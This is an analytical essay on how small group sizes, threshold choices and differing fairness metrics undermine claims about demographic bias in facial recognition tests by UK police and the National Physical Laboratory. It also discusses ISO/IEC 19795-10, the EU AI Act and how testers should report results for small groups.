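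A second figure from the same test is much less reliable. Press coverage said that false positives could be almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women (9.9% divided by 0.1%). The 0.1% seems to come from a single false positive, because the average and the standard error for the 168 White people are both 0.04%, and the two are equal when only one person in a group has any errors. One false positive in about 800 searches of White women is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%, which would make the ratio about 14. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.7, where there are more errors to count, the measured ratios are 12 and 5, though the gaps are still large, at 35 and 57 percentage points.

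The threshold the police use matters more than either headline. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces persuaded police leaders to reverse a decision to use a stricter threshold. According to the article, the stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%, and officials refused to say which threshold was now in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the laboratory's rates comes closest to describing real searches.

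Publication was slow. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) did not appear until that December. By then the tested version was several releases old. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that later releases had greatly reduced the bias. The laboratory was right to test the version that police used, but its results provide little information about the newer ones.

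Real searches also use worse photographs than the test, whose pictures were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further checks.

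### When "not significant" becomes "equitable"

The replacement algorithm did far better. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, it found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and returned nobody in any of the 3,914 searches for people who were not. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced that in 2027 police could start using a new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

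The evidence is too weak to support the claim "without bias". The test found no false positives in about 590 searches for Black women, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% if the searches are independent, or 5% if each woman's searches all give the same result. The police also have more than 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many as the test used, and false positives become more common as a database grows. A rate of 1 in 10,000 in the test's database, which the test would probably have missed, would become about 1 in 100 in the police database.

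The true rate may well be lower than that. Across the looser thresholds, Idemia's false positive rate halved for about every 145 points added to the threshold. If that continued, the rate at a threshold of 3500 would be about 0.004% in the test database and 0.4% in a database of 19 million photographs. But this is an extrapolation for everyone combined, and the test had no errors at that threshold that could be used to compare groups.

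The looser threshold of 2010 does produce errors to compare, and Black women again have the highest rate, at 9.1% against 3.6% for Black men. The National Physical Laboratory reports no significant difference by ethnicity and gender (p = 0.068), based on a single test of all six groups. For Cognitec, it had also compared women with men within each ethnicity. Comparing Black women with Black men in the same way for Idemia would give a p-value of about 0.03. A single test of all six groups is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but using different procedures makes the two algorithms harder to compare. With these standard errors, a true gap would need to be about 7 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

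The laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no real consequence for the people affected. The second criterion is easier to meet with a small test than with a large one, so a vendor could meet it by testing five people per group.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how this can affect a verdict. Live systems compare faces in a street with a watchlist and alert officers to matches. The laboratory ran the software on saved video from 2022, in which the same 401 people had walked past police cameras about ten times each. It used the software to compare their faces with 180,000 photographs of other people.

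At a threshold of 55, three people caused all seven false alerts. The group averages imply that one Black woman caused five of them, on about half of her walks. The laboratory found no significant differences and judged the system equitable. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, about 16 of them for Black women. The differences were significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000. The rate for Black women was about five times the overall rate at both thresholds, but only the lower threshold produced enough errors for the test to detect the difference.

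Police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). The laboratory expects the rate to shrink in proportion to the watchlist, so with 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the rate for Black women would be 0.083%. That is just under the limit, but the standard error is also 0.083 percentage points, so the right entry for this group is "unknown".

The police's public summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, makes the result look even better. It mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but reports the findings only for 63 and 55. It gives no group sizes.

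The laboratory's full reports meet most of the checklist. They give the number of people per group, standard errors, thresholds and details of the photographs, and they are better in this respect than NIST's tables. They mainly omit the number of searches per group and a verdict of "unknown".

### Measures that disagree

Testers often combine the results for all groups into one number, and the choice of metric can change which system looks fairer. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by Fime, a testing and certification company, and academic partners, who conclude that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition.

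Group size can cause such disagreements, as two common measures show. One divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is half the average difference between two groups, divided by the average rate, so it is 0 if all groups are equal and 1 if one group has all the errors. Here are invented false match rates for two systems, per 100,000 pairs:

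| System | Rates in four groups | Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 10, 10, 10 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| B | 3, 3, 12, 12 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

System B is fairer by the first measure and system A by the second. Suppose A's rate of 0.1 comes from one false match in a million pairs. Two more false matches would lower A's first measure from 3.2 to 2.4 but its Gini coefficient only from 0.33 to 0.32. The first measure, a ratio, is therefore much more sensitive than the Gini coefficient to chance in a small group with a low error rate.

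The Gini coefficient also helps compare the two British police algorithms. At thresholds that give them similar overall false positive rates, it is 0.72 for Cognitec (threshold 0.8) and 0.32 for Idemia (threshold 2212). This is better evidence than a test without errors can provide that the new algorithm, Idemia, treats groups more evenly. With 45 to 86 people per group, though, both figures are imprecise and probably somewhat too high. The ratio cannot be calculated for Cognitec, because White men had no false positives.

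Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of age-estimation algorithms changes with how much weight each age gets, as well as with demographics and image resolution.

### What the standard and the EU law require

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is the international standard for measuring how biometric performance varies between demographic groups. According to NIST, it requires both the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean. Neither formula includes group size, so two tests with the same error rates get the same scores whether they used 50 people per group or 50,000. A buyer also needs the row of results for each group. The British laboratory's reports follow parts 1 and 2 of the ISO series, which cover biometric testing in general.

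Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. High-risk systems include remote biometric identification but not software that only confirms a person's claimed identity. Developers must also check the data for possible biases and gaps. The article sets no minimum group size or maximum margin of error.

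A representative sample can still include too few people from a small group to test a system on that group. If older women from one minority make up 0.5% of a system's users, a representative sample of 1,000 people contains about five of them. A developer could call that sample representative, while a regulator could reply that five people are too few to have suitable statistical properties for that group. The regulator's reading fits the article's focus on bias better, but the article sets no minimum number. Lacking ethnicity labels is less of an excuse, because the article allows developers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

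Burt (2026), in *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*, reports that NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and European regulators are all raising their testing requirements. Requiring a count and an uncertainty interval for every group would be a useful addition, because a fixed minimum group size would be too strict for large gaps and too lenient for small ones.

### Whether to withhold results for small groups

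The British test included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, 8 women and 16 men. They count towards the overall rates but are left out of the tables by ethnicity. Many testers similarly drop groups below some minimum size, to avoid publishing noisy results or to protect the people in them.

Noise is a weak reason to withhold a small group's results. An accuracy based on eight people is very imprecise, but readers can see this if it is reported with an interval and the word "unknown", whereas an empty space suggests that there was nothing to test. A vendor or newspaper may still quote the figure without its margin. Withholding also prevents anyone from combining results. If ten tests of the same software each include 20 different older women, pooling all 200 reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 2.1 at 90% accuracy, but this is impossible if every tester drops groups of fewer than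 30. A minimum size also gives vendors a reason to recruit fewer people from groups for which they expect bad results.

Privacy is a better reason, especially when the participants know one another. If a table shows that one of eight women caused all of her group's false alerts, a colleague who took part might work out who she is. The risk is greater when the group is defined by something sensitive, such as a disability. It is smaller for a benchmark of public photographs, where anyone can already run the software on each face.

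Leaving out a row may not protect anyone, however, because readers can often recover its figures by subtraction. In the Cognitec test, the overall false positive rate at 0.8 is 2.7%. Even with rounded figures, subtracting the contributions of the six published groups leaves a rate of about 1% to 4% for the 24 people whose results the tables omit. A tester who needs to protect a group must therefore also round the totals more coarsely or withhold a second group.

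The table should treat noisy results and privacy risks differently. When a group is too small to judge but the result wouldn't identify anyone, the tester should publish its counts and interval and mark the verdict "unknown". When the result could identify someone, the tester can keep the row, give the size as "fewer than 10", state that the result is withheld for privacy, and show the full figures to a regulator in confidence. Either way, buyers can see which groups they still need to test.
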